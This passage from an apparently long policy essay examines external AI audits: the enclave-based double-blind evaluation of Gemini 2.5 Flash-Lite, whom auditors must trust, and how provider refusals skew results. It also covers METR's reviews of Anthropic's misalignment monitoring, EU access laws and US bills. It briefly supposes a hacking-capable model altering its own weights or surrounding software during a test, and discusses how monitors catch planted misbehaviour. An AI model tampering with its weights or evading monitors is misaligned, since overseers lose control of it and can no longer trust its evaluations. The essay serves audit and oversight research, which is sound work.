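The organisations showed that they could jointly approve and run a computation on two datasets that neither side saw in full. But they did not have to decide whether to trust the enclave with anything valuable, and OpenMined later wrote that the trial had missed the central milestone for this reason.

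### The double-blind test of a Gemini model

On 27 August 2026, Isaac and colleagues at Google announced a test in which both the provider and the evaluators had real secrets to protect. Google DeepMind provided the weights and inference code of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a commercial model, Google Cloud provided the machine, and OpenMined provided PySyft. AVERI carried out the first evaluation, using questions from MLCommons, an organisation that develops AI benchmarks. Singapore's AI Safety Institute then ran a second evaluation with its own private prompts, designed to draw out content that would be harmful in Singapore in particular.

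Part of the motivation was evidence that test questions often end up in models' training data. *Double Blind Evals*, the technical paper on the pilot, cites a 2024 study by Xu and colleagues that found strong signs of leaked benchmark data in about half of 31 models.

MLCommons drew its prompts from AILuminate, a benchmark that tests whether a model gives hazardous replies. According to MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?*, the benchmark has 12,000 public practice prompts in each language and another 12,000 private ones for official tests. The pilot used prompts from a reserve that no model had ever processed. Their subjects included weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime.

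The enclave was a single virtual machine with Intel's TDX protection and one H100 GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory. It ran in Confidential Space, a Google Cloud service that lets organisations compute on each other's data without revealing them. The paper sets out seven steps for an evaluation of this kind:

1. The model's owner gathers the weights and inference code, the evaluator gathers the prompts and evaluation code, and they agree to work together.
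2. One of them starts the enclave and pays for it. This side can switch the enclave off, but has no other special power over it.
3. Each side asks the enclave for a signed hash of its software.
4. If the two programs have to fit together closely, each side can upload a mock version for the other to test against. For ordinary questions and replies, it may be enough to name a standard interface.
5. Each side uploads its code and secret material, blacking out parts of the code if necessary.
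6. Each side reads what it can see of the other's code. The enclave attests that the hidden parts call only functions on an approved list, and both sides then approve the run.
7. The enclave runs the code and sends the result to whoever the two sides chose in advance.

AVERI encrypted the prompts, and its staff decrypted and judged the replies, whereas MLCommons normally scores AILuminate with a group of specially tuned models. AVERI had helped write the benchmark's definitions of hazards and violations, so its staff knew the standard they were applying. However, MLCommons did not share the prompts broadly with the working groups that wrote those definitions.

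The pilot let AVERI question a commercial model without giving the company the questions in readable form, which is valuable for a secret benchmark. But the replies were the same sort of evidence that AVERI could have collected through an API, and it got no activations and could not fine-tune the model. This is much narrower than the deep access that Apollo Research and others have asked for.

### What AVERI had to take on trust

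The sixth step did not fully work. Gemini's inference code includes Google's own methods as well as functions from open-source libraries. Replacing them all would have taken too much engineering, so AVERI could not inspect all the code or confine it to approved functions. Google told AVERI about this limitation, and AVERI accepted it.

The gap weakens the protection of the prompts, because Google's hidden code had to read them to answer them. The model server communicated through Unix domain sockets, which connect programs on the same machine. This probably reduced the need for network access, but the paper does not claim it proves that the hidden code could not send anything out.

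AVERI also could not rebuild the enclave's operating system and compare the hashes. The operating system's source code is public, Google publishes the expected hashes, and outsiders have validated the build process. But each build uses private signing keys, so nobody else can reproduce the finished file bit for bit. AVERI therefore had better evidence than Google's word alone, but still had to rely on the published hash.

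Finally, Google's own service checked the attestation report and signed the verdict. An evaluator who wants evidence independent of the company under test would prefer someone else to do this. Lugani and Narjala (2026), in *Verifiable, private AI*, announced in June that Confidential Space customers could use a verification service run by Intel instead. A later audit could probably solve this problem fairly easily by using that service, and the evaluator already has to trust Intel because it made the processor.

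Google also ran the data centre, so it had the physical access that attacks such as TEE.fail need. Nothing suggests that Google carried one out, and it would have been a strange risk for a small model that was already on sale. The incentive would be stronger in a test that could delay an important release.

### A test without published scores

Isaac and colleagues refer readers to the technical paper, *Double Blind Evals*, for their findings. The paper describes how the parties ran the evaluation, but it does not report whether Gemini gave dangerous replies or how it otherwise behaved. Isaac and colleagues' announcement and OpenMined's do not report this either. The paper also omits the number of prompts, the running time and the cost.

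This makes sense if the purpose was to test the method. In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage, the institute's founder, describes it as an action-oriented think tank whose pilot projects should take auditing "from 0 to 1 rather than 1 to 100". But a safety audit normally has to produce a finding that someone can use, and the technical paper does not show how the parties would handle an unfavorable one. For example, they might disagree about whether AVERI had correctly judged a reply that Google could not see.

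The paper's figure of less than 5% for the enclave's computing overhead also comes from outside the pilot, from a 2023 Nvidia post. Measurements by Cai and colleagues make the figure plausible for a well-utilized GPU, but the Gemini test does not confirm it.

Half of the 30 people who wrote the paper list Google as an affiliation. Andrew Trask, who is listed first, gives both Google and OpenMined, and Google was one of OpenMined's early funders. To its credit, the paper openly describes the gaps in the set-up, but no independent security team has yet published an attempt to break the set-up.

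### The pilots and the five premises

The table gives a rough rating of how well each pilot supports the argument for an AI version of OPAL. "Untested" means the pilot gave little evidence either way.

| Premise | Recommender systems, 2023 | GPT-2, 2024 | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Met for questions about past recommendations | Met for a few prompts | Met for prompts and replies, untested for internals |
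| Code | Taken on trust | Mostly met, through attestation and joint approval | Partly met, because some of Google's code stayed hidden and Google verified the attestation |
| Model | Taken on trust, since the companies supplied the records | Untested, since no customer service was involved | Untested, since the paper reports no comparison with the public service |
| Answers | Met for statistics, with differential privacy | Untested, since the model was public | Met for this test, since AVERI received the replies |
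| Approval | Not met, since the companies could refuse any question | Not met, since either side could refuse | Not met, since either side could refuse |

The Gemini test was in one sense the strongest of the three on Code, because it used software that the company wanted to protect. The GPT-2 trial looks better in the table partly because it did not use such software.

AVERI could have cheaply improved the evidence on Model by using the test from Gao and colleagues to compare the model in the enclave with the public API. At the model's launch prices, given in *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite is now stable and generally available* (Kilpatrick and Gleicher, 2025), 250 continuations of 50 tokens would cost less than a cent.

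Approval has hardly improved since OPAL, and all the companies in these pilots were volunteers.

### From one GPU to many machines

Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite was the fastest and cheapest model in its family when Google released the stable version in July 2025, though Google called it "frontier-class". By late 2026, it was far behind the leading models. Auditors would most like to examine leading models before release, when a leak, and perhaps also a bad result, would hurt the provider most.

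The leading models are also much larger. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper* puts the largest at hundreds of billions to a few trillion parameters. Flash-Lite ran on one GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory, which can hold at most 40 billion parameters at two bytes each. For a model with two trillion parameters, the weights alone would take up:

`2 trillion parameters × 2 bytes = 4,000 gigabytes = the memory of 50 such GPUs`

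Storing the weights at lower precision or using newer GPUs with more memory would reduce this number. A provider might still need several machines, and each would have to be part of the protected system.

The auditor would then need a valid attestation from every machine. The machines would also have to check one another before exchanging anything, because each holds part of the weights and passes activations to the next. A machine running altered software could copy its share of the weights or try to reconstruct the auditor's questions from the activations. The connections between machines also need encryption that is fast enough not to slow down the GPUs.

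Trask and colleagues warn that, even with encryption, the timing of messages between GPUs could reveal proprietary details of a model. The number of machines and the amount of traffic might also reveal something about its design. Somebody would also have to schedule the work, replace machines that fail, and decide who pays for dozens of GPUs while the two sides resolve disputes about the code.

Pour Demain's test is somewhat encouraging because its enclave held GLM-5.1, a model with about 744 billion parameters, though those weights were already public. Commercial demand may also help, since a cloud company that builds confidential systems for paying customers could offer them to auditors with less extra work. Lugani and Narjala describe Google Cloud's work with Apple to run Apple's private AI service on protected Intel processors and Nvidia's newer Blackwell GPUs. Such systems would still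 need the joint approval and code checks that an audit requires.

*Double Blind Evals* suggests also using enclaves to test models that are skilled at hacking. If the model altered its weights or the software around it, the hash would stop matching and the machine would halt. An ordinary launch measurement could not detect such changes, because it covers only what the enclave loaded at the start. The system would have to keep measuring itself during the test, which the pilot did not demonstrate.

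### Legal agreements and code review

*Double Blind Evals* describes legal agreements and code review as the main bottleneck. They take so much effort because people from several organisations have to understand the arrangement and accept its risks.

The GPT-2 trial fits this view, since people spent almost 27 of the 28 minutes on tasks other than transferring data and running the model. But the trial had only five questions, so it needed very little computation. The audit with 2,000 questions about viruses is a better comparison. If each reply had 500 tokens, the protected H100 in Cai and colleagues' busiest test would take about 18 minutes to generate them all. One lawyer's first reading of the agreement could easily take longer. This supports the paper's conclusion for small models, although an audit that fine-tunes a very large one could still be expensive.

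The paper does not report how much time the legal work and code review take. Beers and Toner thought that keeping the records hidden in the recommender audits had made a long legal review unnecessary, but the Gemini test still needed legal agreements despite much stronger technical protection. One likely reason is that Dailymotion and LinkedIn released statistics from machines they controlled, while Google and the evaluators each had to put a valuable secret into a shared system.

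Some of this work should get quicker with repetition. A provider could reuse a contract, and an evaluator who has already reviewed PySyft and the operating system would need to read only the changes. Reviewers would still have to read the evaluation code, which is different each time, and any inference code for a new model.

Participants in the 2024 trial found the technical detail so overwhelming that they asked for something like the lock icon browsers show for an encrypted website. *Double Blind Evals* makes this a long-term goal for the industry. Such an icon could save time when every check passes. In the Gemini test, though, AVERI had to decide whether to go ahead with some of the code uninspected and with Google verifying its own machine. An icon could show those exceptions, but AVERI would still have needed people who understood them well enough to accept or refuse them.

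## Who must still be trusted

A technical safeguard usually replaces trust in one party with trust in another, so AVERI had to accept some gaps in the Gemini test, and other auditors will face similar decisions. An enclave, for example, lets an auditor rely on the chip maker and whoever guards the building instead of the provider's word about what it ran.

The table covers six ways an audit can go wrong. Each cell lists the people the auditor and her readers have to trust to prevent that failure. The entries assume that the agreement is voluntary and that any enclave runs on a machine in the provider's own data centre.

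| Failure | API | OPAL-style execution | Enclave | Weights transfer | Auditors on site |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong code | Auditor, who runs her own test | Provider | Chip maker, software reviewers, and provider as holder of the hardware | Auditor | Provider, whose machines run the test |
| Wrong model | Provider | Provider | Chip maker for the file loaded, provider for its link to the public service | Provider, for the link to the public service | Provider, though auditors can check its records |
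| Incomplete data | Provider | Provider | Provider | Provider | Provider, though auditors can compare several sources |
| Leaked questions | Provider | Provider | Chip maker, software reviewers, and provider as holder of the hardware | Auditor | Provider, whose devices the auditors use |
| Refused questions | Provider | Provider | Provider | Provider until the transfer, then nobody | Provider |
| Withheld results | Auditor, and provider if the contract restricts publication | Provider | Provider, which can stop the run, and whoever receives the results | Auditor, and provider if the contract restricts publication | Provider, if it may redact the report |

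An enclave helps most with wrong code and leaked questions, although the provider must still be trusted because of known physical attacks. It doesn't help with incomplete data, because the chip can attest to the hash of a usage log but not to whether anyone deleted entries beforehand.

Handing over the weights looks best here only because the table leaves out how much the provider would have to trust the auditor.

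The provider appears in every cell of the row on refused questions. Refusing is also the easiest way to spoil an audit, because a manager only has to send an email, and under a voluntary agreement that breaks no rule. To run the wrong code in an enclave, the provider's staff would have to tamper with a server and keep it secret.

### How refusals distort an honest audit

In OPAL, the operator sits on the committee that judges requests and can still refuse a request afterwards. De Cordes and colleagues also describe inviting the country's privacy authority onto the local steering committee. This gives more outside oversight than PySyft's simplest set-up, where the owner decides alone. But the privacy authority's role is to advise on algorithms and their risks, and it has no duty to insist that the operator answer questions the operator would prefer not to answer.

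Suppose auditors send a provider 200 questions over a year, and that honest answers to 10 of them would be damaging. The provider refuses 19 of the 190 harmless questions for ordinary reasons, such as protecting trade secrets. It also refuses 6 of the 10 damaging ones. It answers the remaining 175 questions truthfully, and 4 of the answers are damaging.

`share of damaging answers among all questions = 10 / 200 = 5%`

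`share of damaging answers among answered questions = 4 / 175 ≈ 2.3%`

The published results make the provider look more than twice as safe as it is, although every result is correct. If the auditors also publish the refusals, readers can see that 25 questions went unanswered. In this example, readers would not know that 6 of the 25, or 24%, would have produced damaging answers, but they would know which questions to be suspicious about.

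The provider can block damaging answers without knowing them in advance. A cautious legal department will tend to refuse questions that sound dangerous, and those are probably the most likely to have damaging answers.

Current industry guidance leaves such choices to the companies. The Frontier Model Forum says that developers bring in outside assessors "at the times and depths most likely to produce meaningful test signals", and that exactly rerunning a provider's tests may be infeasible if the techniques would reveal sensitive intellectual property. Both points are reasonable, but they let the company under examination judge which signals are meaningful and which methods are too sensitive to share.

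### What happened with social media data

Social media companies have tried several arrangements in which outsiders ask the questions and the company holds the data. The most ambitious was a set of studies of Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 American election. Meta worked with a team of outside academics, who registered their plans in advance and had the final say over the papers' contents. To protect users' privacy, Meta's own staff handled the raw data.

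Michael Wagner, a communication researcher at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, observed the project from outside. He wrote in *Science* in 2023 that the studies were rigorous and ethical but not a model for later collaborations. He called the arrangement "independence by permission" because a company that holds the data can limit what researchers study. This is close to how an unmodified OPAL for AI would work, except that the academics had a much stronger right to publish than most AI auditors have had.

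One of the studies replaced some users' algorithmically ranked Facebook feed with a chronological one. The chronological feed contained more material from untrustworthy sources, and the change had no detectable effect on users' polarisation. In 2024, Bagchi and colleagues pointed out in *Science* that Meta had made emergency changes to the ranked feed around the election to reduce misinformation. They estimated that these changes had cut views of untrustworthy news by roughly a quarter. The experiment had therefore compared the chronological feed with a ranked feed that contained less untrustworthy news than usual.

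Meta had spoken publicly about emergency measures at the time, and the original paper had warned that its results might not apply to other periods, so concealment was not proven. Still, an AI audit could go wrong in the same way. If a provider tightened its filters during the month of an audit, even for good reasons, the auditor would describe a service that customers seldom get. She can guard against this by asking for a dated record of every change to the system, including changes in the weeks before and after her test.

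In an earlier project, Facebook gave researchers a large dataset about which web links people saw and shared, supposedly covering all its American users. In 2021 Fabio Giglietto, a researcher at the University of Urbino, noticed that the dataset did not match figures Facebook had published elsewhere. It left out about half of the American users, those whose political leanings Facebook could not infer. Facebook apologised and blamed a technical error.

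The mistake would have been there even if the researchers' code had been flawless. Giglietto found it only because he could compare the data with a second source. An AI auditor working on usage logs could also ask for a second source, such as the number of requests the provider billed for in the same month. If the log contains 40 million conversations and the bills imply 80 million, she should ask about the missing 40 million before she runs anything else.

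TikTok's Virtual Compute Environment comes closest to OPAL's design. Researchers first test their queries on a limited random sample of public data, then submit a script that runs on all of TikTok's public data. TikTok reviews the output to make sure that only aggregated results leave. The environment is useful evidence that a large company can run outsiders' code as a routine service, but TikTok controls which researchers may use it and which results they receive.

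### Taking the decision away from the provider

The most direct remedy is to let somebody else approve the questions. Article 40 of the European Union's Digital Services Act does this for very large online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. A researcher applies to a national regulator, which checks that she belongs to a research organisation, is independent of commercial interests, discloses her funding, can keep the data secure, and will publish her results free of charge. If she qualifies, the regulator sends the platform a data request with a deadline.

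The platform has 15 days to object, and it can do so only if it does not have the data or if access would seriously endanger the security of its service or the protection of confidential information, including trade secrets. It must also propose another way to give the researcher what she needs. The regulator then has 15 days to decide.

This procedure would deal with most of the problems in the example of 200 questions. The provider could still raise its 19 ordinary objections, but it would have to give a reason and suggest an alternative for each. Someone else would judge the reasons, and could not accept "This result could delay our release" as one.

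The main objection to an independent approving body is that it might be bad at the job. Deciding whether a program could leak part of a model takes rare skills, and many of the people who have them work for the providers or used to. The body would also not suffer the harm from a leak if it approved a malicious program. Providers could reasonably ask it to enforce a strict limit on output and to send code only to a protected machine. An independent body is therefore easier to defend for a program that returns 2,000 pass or fail marks than for one that returns gigabytes of activations.

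Deadlines would also create a security risk if requests were approved automatically whenever the provider missed one, because an attacker could get a malicious program through during a busy week. Sending overdue requests to the independent body would be safer. Providers will also need more time to review some programs than others, since a script that counts rows in a log is much easier to check than one that fine-tunes the model.

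Publishing refusals puts some pressure on a provider even without a regulator. Transluce already has the right to report which requests OpenAI refuses during its visit. But a list of refusals can mislead readers if the auditor pads it with requests that no provider could accept. It can also reveal secrets, because competitors who see a refused question about an unannounced training method learn that the method may exist. The auditor could instead publish the number of refusals, the general subject of each one and the reason given, and show the full requests to a trusted third party.

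### What auditors learn from internal documents

An independent body can ensure that a program runs, but some questions require an auditor to read documents and talk to staff. The lowest of AVERI's four assurance levels is a time-limited audit of particular systems, and the highest involves continuous checking. Brundage and colleagues recommend the lowest level as a baseline for frontier developers and the second level as a near-term goal for the most advanced ones. To reach the higher levels, a company would need to give auditors access to internal evidence that they cannot get just by sending code to run.

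Anthropic's recent dealings with METR are the best public record of what documents can add. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) presents the company's case on misalignment (a model pursuing goals its developer did not intend) as eight claims. Two of these are that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that the expected harm from misalignment Anthropic already knows about is low. A program could test parts of these claims, for example by planting bad behaviour in a log and counting how often the monitoring software flags it, but deciding whether the claims together make a convincing argument takes judgement.

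In October, METR tentatively agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophic harm was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". The internal version included examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public, and these led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

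An auditor who sent code would have learned this only if she already knew what to ask. She might have asked for the share of bad behaviour that the monitor caught in a test, received a respectable percentage, and never learned about the cases that worried METR.

Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as fairly lightweight, and they based it solely on Anthropic's internal report. They had to trust the company to have included the evidence that mattered, just as a programmer analyzing a log has to trust that the log is complete. If the report gives a catch rate for the monitor, the reviewers could have sent code to recalculate that rate from the full logs, then investigated any mismatch.

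METR's second set of findings concerns how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, a number that a program could in principle have produced. Anthropic had publicly described the speed-up as significant "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), an article on a consultancy's website, reports that the private report put the central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true overall figure exceeded two. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

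The public statement was accurate about the central estimate, but omitting the uncertainty changed the impression it gave readers. This matters because companies attach safety measures to thresholds. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

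### Who decides what the public reads

The terms of publication vary, even for the same evaluator and company. For the October review, Anthropic could veto publication and redact any part of the text. It made no redactions, and METR changed some wording and details of its method but none of its conclusions. Readers can therefore be fairly confident in this review, but the terms were still poor, because readers cannot tell how Anthropic would have used its veto on a harsher one.

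On 15 October, Anthropic announced better terms in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). A METR team would have access like an employee's and publish its own risk assessments. Сизов (2026) reports in a Ukrainian news article, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, that six METR researchers received company laptops, office space and internal tools. According to the same report, Anthropic gave up its veto and may ask for redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customers' data, legally privileged material and model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it does not reveal what Anthropic removed.

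METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) appeared three weeks later. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic could redact any non-public information. That is hard to reconcile with narrow categories unless the assessment ran on different terms or the categories are broad in practice. METR could disclose that the redactions existed and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

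Some of the redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they hid. Much of the hidden evidence also had several plausible interpretations, and an outside scientist who would have interpreted it differently from METR cannot see it.

Cotra, who works at METR, had warned against this outcome in September. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) accepts that readers must trust evaluators not to lie outright, but argues that readers should not also have to trust their judgement on difficult scientific questions. Cotra therefore wants evaluators to publish as much of the underlying evidence as they can. Other companies could then copy safety methods that work, and outsiders could tell careful evaluators from those friendly to the developer.

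Sent code is easier for outsiders to check than a review of documents, because the auditor can publish her program, the exact question it answers and the number it returned, and other researchers can dispute any of the three. If she writes the program with publication in mind, she can usually do this without exposing a trade secret. In its own investigation of an incident at OpenAI and Hugging Face, however, METR published an appendix on its methods but not its prompts or code.

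Cotra also doubts that verification is the most urgent task, because companies' current claims about losing control of AI are too vague to verify or disprove. This is a serious difficulty for an AI version of OPAL, because a claim like "the risk is low" can't be turned into a function until somebody proposes a measurable version of it. People inside the company are probably better placed to do this than someone who has only seen a mock object.

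Independence is harder to guarantee than access. Anthropic requires that evaluators hold no equity in the company they evaluate and not depend on it financially. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) argues that METR is not, because it has too few staff, its people have close social ties to AI companies' employees and share an office building with some of them, and Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it has granted. By comparison, accountants would generally have to withdraw from auditing someone they had lived with or dated.

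METR's findings are some evidence against the charge that it is too friendly, since a captured reviewer would be unlikely to write that a client's report was far from adequate. The objection about revocable authority is much harder to answer, because Anthropic can dismiss reviewers when it dislikes their conclusions. Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators place resident examiners inside the largest banks, but a bank cannot dismiss its examiners for that reason.

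More evaluators would help a little. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in a single assessment for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). When several companies accept the same terms, a refusal by one is easier to notice. METR stated that no redacted information was important to its conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise.

### The provider's reasons for caution

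Providers have good reasons to be careful about whom they let in. Hurel and colleagues sort the security risks of outside evaluation into seven categories. These include model theft, stolen login credentials, accidental exposure, and access that persists after it should end. Staff of frontier companies took part in the workshops behind this list, so it reflects providers' concerns well, though evaluators also contributed.

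METR's experience supports the concern. METR (2026) disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its API keys in March and spent a substantial amount of its credits. The key worked only for public models. In May, attackers systematically probed METR's public systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data through an endpoint it had exposed by mistake. METR believes nobody obtained sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security. A provider should consider these incidents when deciding whether to give a small nonprofit its unreleased models.

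Secrecy can also serve safety. Anthropic described its redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". If a report on how much AI speeds up research also explained how to do it, other companies, including those with weaker safeguards, might use it to move faster. The same redactions protect Anthropic's commercial position, and an outsider can't tell how much each motive contributed.

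OPAL-style execution addresses some security concerns better than the alternatives. Auditors do not need company laptops, which could be lost, and an attacker who steals an auditor's password can submit code for review but cannot browse internal documents. If the provider runs an auditor's program once and returns a small result, the auditor's access ends with the run. By contrast, auditors who work on site remember much of what they see, and some may work for a competitor in a few years.

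For the same reason, security is a weak justification for refusing a program with a tiny output. A provider that declines to release 250 bytes of pass and fail marks should have to explain which secret they would reveal. An independent reviewer with access to the code could check the explanation without making either public.

### Legal power to demand access

A law can prevent the provider from withdrawing. The European Union has gone furthest in this direction. Under Article 92 of its AI Act, the AI Office, part of the European Commission, can evaluate a general-purpose AI model to investigate risks on a European scale, or to assess compliance when the documents it has requested are not enough. The Commission may appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation, and it can demand access through an API or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code".

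The request must set a deadline and mention the possible fines. A provider that does not give access can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. The Act set August 2026 as the start of these enforcement powers.

The wording seems broad enough to cover running an evaluator's code on the provider's machines, which might be the easiest way to comply for a provider worried about protecting its weights. But the power belongs to the Commission, so an independent auditor would have to persuade officials to ask her question or be appointed as one of their experts. It is also less clear how far the power covers models that a company uses only internally.

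The EU's July 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI covers more everyday cases. Signing is voluntary and gives companies a recognised way to show that they comply with the Act. Under its safety and security chapter, signatories commit to using independent outside evaluators for the riskiest models, unless the model is similarly safe to one already assessed or they cannot find a qualified evaluator after a proper search. They also commit to giving such evaluators free access to the model after release, including its chains of thought and the version with the fewest safeguards.

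Two further promises in the code concern failures listed in the table. Signatories agree not to train on the evaluators' questions or the model's answers without permission, which addresses leaked questions by contract instead of by hardware. They also agree not to retaliate against evaluators who follow the company's disclosure policy, which normally may not delay publication by more than 30 business days. However, the provider still chooses the evaluators, and a company can decline to sign, as Meta did.

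Companies take such duties more seriously when they are enforced. In December 2025 the Commission fined the social network X 120 million euros under the Digital Services Act, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data. No AI auditor in the United States has been able to rely on a comparable penalty, and access there still depends on agreements and pledges. Anthropic has signed what it calls the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies promised to work with independent auditors or evaluators, but such a promise depends on each company's willingness to keep it.

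In early December 2026, Congress had three major AI proposals before it, none of which had become law. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, compared them that month in *The strongest AI bills yet*. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies.

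Government evaluators on site would be closer to the bank examiners in Anthropic's comparison, because the company could not dismiss them. They could read documents and demand that a program be run, so the company could no longer end an inquiry by refusing a question. Even if Congress passed the draft bill, most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

If the law compels providers to give access, more people must be trusted. A government could use its access to favour a domestic company or to learn about capabilities it wants for its own purposes, and a new administration could tell its evaluators to stop investigating. Bucknall and colleagues' warning about badly designed requirements also applies, since an evaluator with a legal right to access everything is an attractive target for spies. A narrower law would carry less of this risk. It could require the provider to run approved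 code on a named model by a fixed date and release the agreed result, while leaving the weights where they are.
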